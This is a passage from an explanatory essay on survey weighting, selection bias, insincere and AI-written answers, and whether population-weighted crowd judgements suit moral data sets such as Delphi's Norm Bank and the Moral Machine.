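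A correlation of 0.005 here reflects a considerable difference in behaviour, although it looks negligible. Of every 10,000 people who condemn the act, 5 take part, compared with 3 of every 10,000 who don't condemn it. The sample therefore contains 62,500 people who condemn the act and 37,500 who don't.

Meng takes the figure of 0.005 from a large online survey about the 2016 US election, where the correlation for reporting a vote for Donald Trump was about −0.005. This figure can't be applied directly to small annotator pools, because when a population is evenly divided, the correlation can't exceed √(*f* ÷ (1 − *f*)), which is only 0.0007 for 137 people out of 250 million. For small pools, it is easier to use the ratio between the two sides' chances of taking part, because a given ratio has the same effect on the expected mean at any sample size.

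| People who condemn the act, compared with others | Expected raw mean when the truth is 50% | Most that any number of annotators can be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times as likely to take part | 52.4% | 441 random respondents |
| 1.25 times as likely | 55.6% | 81 |
| 1.67 times as likely | 62.5% | 16 |
| 2 times as likely | 66.7% | 9 |

With a ratio of 1.67, a pool of 137 people is about as accurate as 14 random respondents, once chance error is included. Expanding the pool to 100,000 by recruiting in the same way would raise the equivalent number of random respondents to 16.

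A small unrepresentative pool is less misleading than a large one because its margin of error is wider. If the population is evenly divided on an item and selection bias adds 5 percentage points to one answer, a standard 95% confidence interval includes the true share about 90% of the time with 50 annotators, but almost never with 5,000.

Meng also extends the formula to weighted averages. Weighting ideally brings ρ closer to zero, but unequal weights also multiply the error by roughly the square root of Kish's design effect. For the cousin's wedding, the design effect was 1.56, with a square root of 1.25, so the weights have to reduce the correlation by more than a fifth to bring the estimate closer to the truth. In the 12 online samples with larger errors after weighting, the weights evidently didn't reduce the correlation enough.

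ρ is the correlation between whether people take part and how they answer. An analyst can't estimate it from the labels alone, because everyone who supplied one took part. The analyst also needs the true population figure, which Meng had from election results. For a moral data set, this means asking the annotators some questions whose answers are already known for the population.

### Weighting on trial

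Pew has run the largest tests of this kind. In its 2018 study, Mercer and colleagues compared more than 30,000 interviews from three opt-in panels with 24 benchmarks from high-quality federal surveys. The average bias was 8.4 percentage points before weighting. Their best procedure reduced it to 6 points, so about 70% of the bias remained.

The choice of variables mattered more than the choice of method. Adding party, ideology, voter registration and evangelical identity to the basic demographics reduced the average bias by a further 1.4 points. Replacing raking with more complex methods never reduced it by more than another 0.3 points. The largest improvement was for political engagement, where weighting on demographics alone reduced the bias of 22.3 points by 2.9 points, and weighting on both demographic and political variables reduced it by 11.7. But the political variables made estimates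 slightly worse for questions about personal finance.

When Mercer and colleagues raked on both sets of variables, increasing the sample from 2,000 to 8,000 narrowed the average margin of error from ±1.8 to ±0.5 points but left the average bias at 6.3 points.

Most of the benchmarks are facts about people, such as whether they vote or use a tablet, so we can't treat the 6 points as the likely error in moral labels. The study also looked at opinions, for which no official figures exist. Demographic weighting hardly changed estimated support for the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health-insurance law, but adding the political variables lowered the estimate from 51% to 46%. This resembles the invented case of family duty, where weighting by age changed nothing.

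Gelman replied to the study in a blog post, *The most important aspect of a statistical analysis* (2018). He agreed that data matter more than methods but was surprised that Pew had left out MRP. In his view, complex methods are valuable because they let the analyst adjust for more variables. MRP's partial pooling keeps the estimates stable, so the analyst can include most of the variables that seem relevant.

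Mercer answered that many researchers had wrongly concluded from the Xbox poll that MRP can repair even the most unrepresentative data, when the poll had also needed good predictors and population figures for them. Pew had tried flexible methods that can find interactions, but they brought no improvement when the only variables were demographic. Gelman thought he and Mercer agreed, and Pew's later comparison supports this, because MRP and raking were equally accurate for the whole country when they used the same variables.

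For moral labels, both sides' arguments favour a longer questionnaire for annotators. Questions about religious attendance, party and a few general moral attitudes would probably be more useful than finer age bands, if a good national survey includes identically worded questions. MRP could then adjust for all of them at once. With only age, sex, race and education, MRP is unlikely to estimate the population average much better than raking does.

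Exchangeability also seems to be the most common weak point. *Selection Bias in Nonprobability Surveys*, a dissertation on the three conditions, examined ten opt-in samples, including one from Mechanical Turk, and split their bias on six measures of civic engagement by condition. A large majority of the bias came from a lack of exchangeability. Civic engagement may be an extreme case, since people who volunteer for surveys could well volunteer for other things too, so the same analysis for moral judgements would be useful.

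### Opt-in and probability samples today

Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compares three opt-in samples with three probability-based ones, using 29,937 interviews from the summer of 2021. Pew weighted all six samples by the same procedure and checked them against 28 benchmarks.

| Average error in percentage points | Opt-in samples | Probability-based panels |
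|---|---|---|
| All adults | 5.8 | 2.6 |
| Aged 18 to 29 | 11.2 | 3.6 |
| Hispanic adults | 10.8 | 3.6 |

(The figures for the two groups come from 25 of the benchmarks, on which the opt-in error for all adults was 6.4 points.)

Probability panels have problems too, since people still have to agree to join. All three panels overestimated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, while two of the opt-in samples came within 1 point of the actual figure. Checking turnout alone would have suggested that the opt-in samples were better, so a single benchmark is a poor test.

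The Sentience Institute, which surveys Americans about the moral status of AI, provides a closer comparison for moral labels. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compares the answers that 1,510 people from Prolific and 1,099 people recruited through Ipsos and other panels gave to the same questions in late 2024. Both samples were close to the census on age and sex, but after weighting they still differed significantly on 82% of the items. For example, 57% of the Prolific sample supported a ban on developing sentient AI, compared with 66% of the Ipsos sample.

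Demographics explained little of the difference between the Prolific and Ipsos samples. On an index of moral concern for AI, the Prolific sample scored 2.51 and the Ipsos sample 2.94. Pauketat and colleagues analysed this gap with the Oaxaca-Blinder method, and 95.7% of it remained unexplained by age, sex, income, politics, experience with AI and the other characteristics in their model. On an index of how much mind people attribute to AI, the Prolific sample scored 5.0 points lower than the Ipsos sample. Based on their characteristics, the Prolific respondents should have scored about 2.2 points higher, so the adjustment widened the gap to 7.2 points.

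The effective sample size did not reflect any of this. For Prolific, it was 1,269, or 84% of the actual size, because the quotas had already balanced the sample on the characteristics used for weighting.

The comparison has limitations. With samples this large, even small differences can be statistically significant. The Ipsos weights covered six characteristics, including education and income, but the Prolific weights covered only age, sex and race, so some of the 82% could come from the Prolific sample's higher level of education. More importantly, Pauketat and colleagues call the Ipsos sample nationally representative because its recruiters matched it to census figures. They don't describe random selection, so the study can show that the two samples' answers differ, but not how far either set is from the public's.

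Prolific respondents may also be unusually unrepresentative on the topic of AI. Among them, 64% had talked with a robot or AI, compared with 29% of the Ipsos sample. Crowdworkers' views on a topic like skipping a wedding might be much closer to the general public's.

### Insincere and AI-written answers

Exchangeability, positivity and composition all concern who is in the sample. Meng's formula also assumes that the recorded answers are what people really think. In *Exploring the assumption that commercial online nonprobability survey respondents are answering in good faith*, Kennedy, Mercer and Lau (2024) found that commercial opt-in samples often contain insincere answers, which they call *bogus responding*. In the 2021 study, 8% of opt-in respondents answered "yes" to at least 10 of 16 unrelated questions, as did 19% of those who said they were Hispanic. On the probability panels, the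 figures were between 1% and 2%.

In February 2022, Pew Research Center asked opt-in respondents whether they had a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. Twelve percent of those under 30 said yes, as did 24% of those who said they were Hispanic and 2% of those who said they weren't. The true share rounds to zero. Pew suspects that some people misstate their background to get past screening questions and collect the reward. In *Comments* on the article by Kennedy and colleagues, Elliott (2024) highlights this deliberate misreporting of demographics as a new finding.

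False demographics are especially bad for weighting because they put people in the wrong strata. Suppose that 10% of an annotator pool reports being Hispanic, compared with 20% of the population, and that half of all sincere people condemn an act. Bogus annotators condemn everything, and they make up 24% of the annotators who report being Hispanic and 2% of the rest. The share who condemn the act is then 62% in the Hispanic stratum and 51% in the other. The raw mean is 52.1% and the post-stratified mean is 53.2%, while the true figure is 50%. Weighting increases the error by about half because it gives more influence to the stratum with the larger share of bogus answers.

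Removing bogus respondents is hard. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) reports a test of three screening methods. One of them, matching respondents to official voter files, increased the error because it also removed genuine respondents. In principle, a statistical method could also correct for selection and inaccurate answers together, and *Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys* (2024) is one attempt.

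Language models are another source of survey answers that don't reflect anyone's views. Estimates of how common these answers are depend heavily on the platform and on what researchers count. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy in the summer of 2025. Based on signs such as pasted text, they suspected that under 10% of participants on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk had used AI for at least one written answer. They could not confirm this, and their count would include people who used AI only to polish their grammar.

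In a preprint, Andrew Gordon, a researcher at Prolific, and his colleagues used a detection tool to look for surveys that chatbots had completed by themselves. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but around 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. Gordon thinks the flagged responces came mostly from older, scripted bots, because the responses were so poor. In a test, the tool had correctly classified 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 completed by people. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who has shown that AI agents can pass as survey respondents, objects that outsiders can't check the tool and that Prolific has a financial interest in the result.

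In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that people who get help from a chatbot are a different problem from agents that run their own accounts, and that nobody has shown such agents to be widespread. Gordon co-wrote the paper, and Rothschild used to advise Prolific. The distinction is still useful, and it explains much of the gap between 80% and 16%. But both studies found Mechanical Turk to be by far the worst source, and it supplied most of the older moral data sets.

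Workers wrote the rules in Social Chemistry before ChatGPT existed, so this problem doesn't affect them. It matters more for new data, especially data used to test a model. If annotators let a language model answer for them, the analyst will be comparing one model with another, and a close match will be little evidence of what people think. Workers have less reason to use a chatbot for simple "wrong" or "not wrong" questions than for written answers, but its use is also harder to detect.

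### A decision procedure

An analyst can combine these checks into five steps. Suppose 600 annotators judge an act, the post-stratified mean is 65%, and the question is whether most adults condemn it.

1. **Count the filled cells.** Suppose the empty strata hold 5% of the population. The population mean then lies between 0.95 × 65% = 62% and 67%, even if the other strata are exactly right. If this range already includes 50%, the analyst should merge strata, and say so, or recruit the missing people.

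2. **Compute the effective sample size.** If it is 400, the margin of error is a little under 5 points, and the range grows to about 57% to 71%. The margin covers chance only. Langer Research (2026), a polling firm, quotes guidance from the American Association for Public Opinion Research that calls it misleading to report a margin of sampling error for an opt-in sample.

3. **Check weighted estimates against known benchmarks.** The annotators should also answer several questions from a good probability survey, preferably on related subjects such as divorce or lying. These questions must stay out of the weighting, because the weighted sample will match anything that the analyst weights on. Suppose the weighted answers miss the benchmarks by 6 points on average and by 9 points at worst. The benchmarks are estimates too, as Mercer and colleagues point out, so a miss of a point or two may mean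 nothing.

4. **Bound the remaining selection.** If the error for this act could be as large as the worst benchmark error, the range becomes 48% to 80%, and the majority is no longer certain. With a worst error of 3 points, the range would have been 54% to 74%, and the analyst could have stopped here.

5. **Collect a small probability sample if the range is too wide.** A simple random sample of 400 respondents has a margin of error of at most 5 points. A real one would need to be somewhat larger to allow for refusals and weighting.

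Step 4 depends on the benchmarks being similar to the act in question, which nobody can guarantee, so the analyst can also check how strong selection would have to be to overturn the result. At 65%, there are 1.86 annotators who condemn the act for each one who doesn't. If the population were evenly split, people who condemn the act would therefore have to be about 1.86 times as likely to annotate as others in the same stratum. A difference that large seems unlikely for a question about weddings on a general crowdwork site, but less so if the task's title told workers it was about religion.

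Meng recommends giving small, high-quality sources far more weight than their size suggests. This applies if the analyst pools the 600 annotators' existing answers with the probability sample. If the annotators' typical selection error is 6 points, their answers are about as informative as those of 55 random respondents. A probability sample of 400 should then get 88% of the weight in the combined estimate.

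If the same people judge every item in a data set, the first three steps need doing only once, because the strata, weights and benchmark questions depend on the pool rather than the item. Where each item has only a handful of annotators, as in most moral data sets, the margin in step 2 will rule out firm conclusions about single acts, even before selection is considered. The procedure can still be informative about averages over many acts, such as how harshly the pool judges broken promises compared with the public.

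## Whether a population's average judgement is the right comparison

Suppose that an analyst has passed every check and knows that exactly half of a country's adults think it is wrong to skip the cousin's wedding. A model trained on the raw labels puts the figure at 38%. If its developers present this as an estimate of public opinion, it is 12 points too low. But if the model's job is to advise people, the analyst also needs a reason why its advice should follow public opinion at all. The argument could go like this:

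1. A model that a public uses should answer to that public.
2. The people who happened to label its data have no special authority.
3. Weighting gives each group in the public its due share of influence.
4. So the weighted average is a better standard than the raw label mean.

The conclusion only ranks one average above another, so someone could accept it and still think both are poor guides to right and wrong. The three premises are also less secure than they look.

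### Which public should count

The relevant public could be all adults in a country, the people who use the model, or the people its advice affects. Suppose 30% of younger people and 70% of older people condemn skipping a wedding. The average judgement would then depend on the age mix of the public chosen.

| Target population | Aged 45 or older | Call the act wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 50% | 50% |
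| Users of the model | 25% | 40% |
| Relatives whom the guest would let down | 65% | 56% |

All adults are evenly split, while most users say "not wrong" and most of the relatives say "wrong". Users have a claim to be the comparison group because they chose the model and will live with its advice. But a model that advises landlords about evictions surely shouldn't reflect only landlords' judgements. Counting the people affected avoids this, but they differ from one act to the next, so every item would need its own weights. "All adults" is the easiest choice because a census describes them, but that is only a practical advantage. A model used in several countries also needs a weight for each country, and the Moral Machine researchers left open how to set those weights.

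Even "all adults" needs a rule for who counts. The 2024 Korean census counted 1.9 million foreign residents aged 19 or over, about 4% of adults, but the resident register leaves them out. Song and Hong found that the error left after raking also depended on which official count they used, and they conclude that the right reference depends on which population one means to represent. For an election poll, that is the electorate, but no law defines whose moral judgements a model should reflect. Whether to include foreign residents makes little difference to the average, though. If they condemned an act 20 points more often than nationals, including them would raise the average by less than a point, compared with the 16-point gap between users and relatives in the table.

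Choosing which public a model should serve doesn't show that the model should repeat that public's average opinion. Doctors and judges also serve the public, but few people want them to poll it before each decision.

### Rawls's competent judges

Delphi seems to reflect the moral outlook of its annotators. Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, adapted standard morality questionnaires for it and found that it ranked care and fairness above authority, purity and loyalty. They expected this pattern from young, English-speaking North Americans. The annotators never took the questionnaires, so the match is inferred from other research on similar people. Fraser and colleagues question whether a model should mirror its annotators, and it is hard to see why 137 crowdworkers should have special authority, though some other pool of people might.

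The philosopher John Rawls described what such a pool could look like in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, published in 1951. The procedure has four steps:

1. Select competent judges. They need only normal intelligence, but they must know the relevant facts, weigh reasons with an open mind, try to allow for their own prejudices, and be able to consider other people's interests as carefully as their own.
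2. Collect their considered judgements. These concern real conflicts of interest, preferably ordinary ones, in which the judge has nothing to gain or fear. The judge has looked into the facts, given all sides a hearing and feels sure of the answer, without having worked it out from an ethical principle. Other competent judges must also agree about similar cases.
3. Look for principles that would lead anyone who applied them to the same judgements, case by case.
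4. Test the principles. Competent judges should come to accept them after open discussion and find that they help with disputed cases. When a principle conflicts with one of their judgements, they should sometimes conclude that the judgement was the mistake.

Rawls defines competence without reference to race or class, because neither has any known connection with gaining knowledge. The Social Chemistry workers therefore gain no authority from being mostly white and educated. Their qualifying quiz tested their ability to write rules rather than to judge fairly. The second premise is therefore right about this pool, though it could be wrong about a pool selected by Rawls's criteria.

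Rawls's reasoning is an equal problem for census weights, because a census records how many people are over 45 but not how many have listened to both sides. Rawls does give a reason to recruit widely, since one sign of competence is having experienced the interests at stake. That supports including people from every group a question affects, but it doesn't imply that each group's weight should equal its share of the population.

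Rawls's requirement that competent judges agree also rules out most of the items that weighting could change. If a third of the judges decide one way, a third decide the other way and a third don't know, he counts none of their answers. By that standard, neither the 38% nor the 50% for the wedding would be usable.

Jiang and colleagues present Delphi as a large-scale version of Rawls's procedure, which they describe as showing moral scenarios to various people and looking for patterns in their answers. This description omits most of what made the answers of Rawls's judges worth collecting. A crowdworker who reads one line about a quarrel hasn't investigated it or heard from the other side. Jiang and colleagues mention that critics have questioned the competence of such judges. They also cite evidence that philosophical intuitions are stable across demographic groups, which Stich and Machery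 dispute. But groups can agree without any of them having looked into the facts.

### Correcting a shared prejudice

Jiang and colleagues accept that a model trained on crowd judgements can pick up prejudices that the crowd shares. They point out that Rawls later argued for working "from both ends", a method called *reflective equilibrium*, in which people revise principles to fit their judgements and judgements to fit their principles. (The last test in the 1951 procedure already allows a principle to overturn a judgement, so the change was smaller than they suggest.)

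One test of prejudice in Delphi combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social identities, in statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of the 8,094 statements, and roughly 6% of those about socioeconomic groups such as poor or homeless people. Changing "have the right" to "should have the right" reduced the overall rejection rate to 0.2%, so some of the errors may reflect how the world is rather than how the annotators thought it should be.

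The researchers then tried two remedies. For Delphi+, they selected 78,131 questions the public had asked the online demonstration, many about race or gender, and paid crowdworkers to correct Delphi's answers. Training on the corrections reduced the 1.3% to 0.7%. The second remedy, Delphi-Hybrid, combines Delphi's predictions with ten rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". It was 3.7% more accurate on morally charged trick questions but 2.0% less accurate on the Norm Bank.

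Delphi+ still gets its answers from crowdworkers. It can help when the workers reject a prejudice but the original data contained too few questions about it. In the invented society where 90% of people condemn interracial marriage, extra questions would only have produced more condemnation. Correcting that verdict requires a standard from outside the labels, such as the Universal Declaration or Gert's rules. Olson makes the same point in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, writing that purely descriptive models have to "get lucky" with ethical inputs.

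In the usual tests, a model that corrected a prejudice in the labels would lose accuracy because it is scored against those labels. Part of Delphi-Hybrid's loss of accuracy on the Norm Bank could still be ordinary error. Scoring a model against post-stratified labels wouldn't help if the population shares the prejudice.

### Proportional weights and outvoted minorities

The influence a group should have may differ from its share of the population. In the chatbot exchange about a "lynching tree", 70% of Black raters but only 36% of White raters called the reply unsafe, and after the sample was weighted towards the US population, "unsafe" was no longer the majority judgement. If only these two groups counted, Black raters would need 41% of the weight to make it the majority again, far more than their share of the population.

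One could argue that Black raters should have extra weight, because a joke about lynching threatens them and not the White raters. Weights would then have to reflect what each group has at stake, which no census records. The same principle would give Catholics extra weight in judging the angry comment about their Church, which its supporters might like less. If analysts could adjust the stakes item by item, they could get almost any verdict they wanted, so they would need to set the rule before seeing the labels.

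Losing one vote is tolerable, but a minority with consistently different views could lose on every disputed item. Suppose 30% of the population always disagrees with the other 70% about a certain type of act. If the model returns the majority verdict each time, its verdict will never match the minority's view of those acts, even though perfectly proportional weights give the minority 30% of the votes.

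Averaging people's priorities instead of their verdicts helps only partly. Noothigattu and colleagues proposed this in 2018 for the Moral Machine data. They described each person by a list of numbers (a vector) for how much age, the number of lives and other features matter to that person, and had the car follow the average vector. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, analysed a simplified case with two groups, each unanimous. If the options vary evenly in all directions, the share of cases on which two vectors disagree is the angle between them divided by 180°. The minority therefore wins this share of the disputes:

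angle between the average vector and the majority's ÷ angle between the two groups' vectors.

For a minority of 30%, this works out as follows:

| Cases on which the groups disagree | Angle between them | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 60° | 28% |
| Half | 90° | 26% |
| Five sixths | 150° | 13% |

So the minority gets less than its proportional share, and the shortfall is worst when the groups disagree most. This assumes that people answer honestly. Feffer and colleagues show that if the groups can misreport their priorities to influence the result, the majority wins every dispute whenever there is a stable outcome in which neither group randomises its answers. Crowdworkers who don't know what their labels are for have little reason to misreport, but people might do so if they knew that a survey would set a car's rules.

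Following a randomly chosen person each time would settle 30% of disputes in the minority's favour on average, and nobody would have a reason to lie. But the verdict on any one act would depend on chance. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) instead looks for rules that share influence across a series of decisions. In its tests on Moral Machine data, a single combined model performed much like approval voting, in which the option with the most approvals wins, which suggests that the model favoured majority opinions.

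### Keeping the whole distribution

Another response is to keep the disagreement. Researchers in *perspectivist* language processing preserve each annotator's judgement rather than merging them into one label. Work on *pluralistic alignment* asks what a model should then do with the different views. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish three aims, which they illustrate with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets:

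- **Overton pluralism** covers the range of views that people hold, such as expanding the streets broadly, expanding them with exemptions, or leaving things as they are.
- **Steerable pluralism** answers from a stated perspective, such as giving priority to people with limited mobility.
- **Distributional pluralism** reproduces how common each view is, for example 50%, 30% and 20%.

For a yes-or-no item, the average gives the whole distribution, because if 50% call an act wrong, the other 50% don't. Converting the 50% into a single verdict loses information, as does leaving out that it combines 30% of one age group with 70% of another. On a five-step scale, the average itself loses information, because an act that everyone rates as neutral has the same mean as one that half the public rates "very bad" and the other half "very good".

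Survey weights matter most for distributional pluralism, which depends on correct population shares. Overton pluralism can work with wrong shares, but a pool with no older people might miss a view entirely. Steerable pluralism requires the model to represent each group accurately, regardless of the group's size, so population shares don't matter but selection within strata is still a problem.

Keeping the distribution also avoids some contradictions. Suppose the public consists of three equal groups:

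| | Breaking a promise is always wrong | Skipping the wedding breaks a promise | Skipping the wedding is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Group 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Group 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A model that learned the three majority verdicts would be inconsistent, even though each group is consistent. Weighting can't fix this, because the groups already have the right weights. Fraser and colleagues expected that averaging over annotators could make Delphi's principles inconsistent for this kind of reason.

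But a model sometimes has to act. A content filter must either show a post or block it, and knowing that opinion is divided doesn't settle which it should do. Matching the distribution of a population's judgements also reproduces its prejudices as faithfully as matching the average does.

### Talat and colleagues' objection to crowd judgements

The difficulties so far concern whose judgements to count and how to combine them. In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) object to teaching a model ethics from crowd judgements of short texts at all, using Delphi as their main example.

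Part of their case is that a one-line description leaves out context that could change the verdict. They cite an experiment in which people resolved moral dilemmas differently in virtual reality than on paper. Some of Delphi's answers also aren't about morality, such as "it's bad" for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy. Weighting the annotators differently wouldn't add context or separate moral judgements from health advice.

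Talat and colleagues also reject the comparison with the wisdom of crowds. In a well-known contest to guess the weight of an ox, the average guess was very close. They call it a category error to treat morality as the same type of question. Even someone who believes in moral facts has reason to distrust average moral judgements, because averaging cancels errors in different directions but leaves any error that most people share. Talat and colleagues give the example of prejudice against Roma people, which a majority holds in some parts of Europe.

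Finally, they argue that moral views improve through dissent, as when people came to reject slavery. They describe a model trained on today's judgements as "populism without democracy", because nobody can debate with it and nobody is accountable for its verdicts.

Jiang and colleagues say that Delphi predicts people's judgements and doesn't prescribe moral truth, that they released the Norm Bank without necessarily endorsing the judgements in it, and that Delphi isn't ready to be an authoritative guide. Talat and colleagues had objected to an earlier version of this defence, arguing that giving a moral judgement is normative whatever the developers intend.

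The defence works well for the Norm Bank, which records some people's answers. It is weaker for Delphi, whose output is "It's wrong" rather than "Most of our annotators would call this wrong". Jiang and colleagues also used Delphi to choose the most morally positive sentences for computer-generated stories, so its verdicts serve as a standard for what the program writes as well as a prediction.

Talat and colleagues would prefer models that assist people and leave ethics to them, but this doesn't remove the problem. Jiang and colleagues point out that millions of people already use chatbots as decision aids. A chatbot asked about skipping a wedding will give some response, even if its developers never trained it on moral labels. Its developers could use a weighted survey to find out how people see the act and still decide, openly and with reasons, that the chatbot should respond differently.

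### Judging people, machines and programmers

Most moral data sets contain judgements of human acts, but people might apply different standards to a machine. Chen and Xie (2026) tested this in *The Alignment Target Problem* with 1,002 US adults on Prolific. They randomly assigned each participant to one of four versions of a scenario in which a runaway mine train will kill four miners unless someone diverts it onto a side rail, where it will kill one.

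| Whose decision participants judged | Permissible to divert the train | Should divert it |
|---|---|---|
| A human repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| A repair robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| A repair robot that the company's engineers had programmed | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers who programmed the robot to do it | 62.9% | 65.3% |

Participants judged the repairman and the robot similarly, and the 5.6-point gap in the "should" column could easily be chance (p = 0.14). They were stricter when the story mentioned the engineers. The clearest difference is the 13.4-point gap between what the robot should do and what the engineers should program it to do (p = 0.001). The gaps between the repairman and the engineers are about 8 points on both questions and only borderline significant (p = 0.050 and 0.058). In every version, a majority approved of diverting the train.

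Chen and Xie suggest two explanations. One is that programming a robot turns a tragic exception into a standing policy. The other is that some people may object to leaving such decisions to a machine at all. If the first is right, the same objection could apply to a chatbot that gives many people the same advice, though one dilemma about killing is weak evidence when the advice is about weddings.

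If the 8-point gap is real, an analyst could estimate the public's view of the repairman perfectly and still overestimate the figure for the engineers by 8 points. Weighting wouldn't remove this difference, just as it wouldn't remove the one between Bigman and Gray's two versions of their question. The two questions also don't measure quite the same thing. Of the 333 participants who called diverting the train impermissible, 89 said that it should happen anyway, so even a correct "impermissible" label doesn't always settle what to advise. Developers who want a standard for an advice model could ask a sample of the public both whether skipping the wedding is wrong and what the model should tell someone who plans to skip it.
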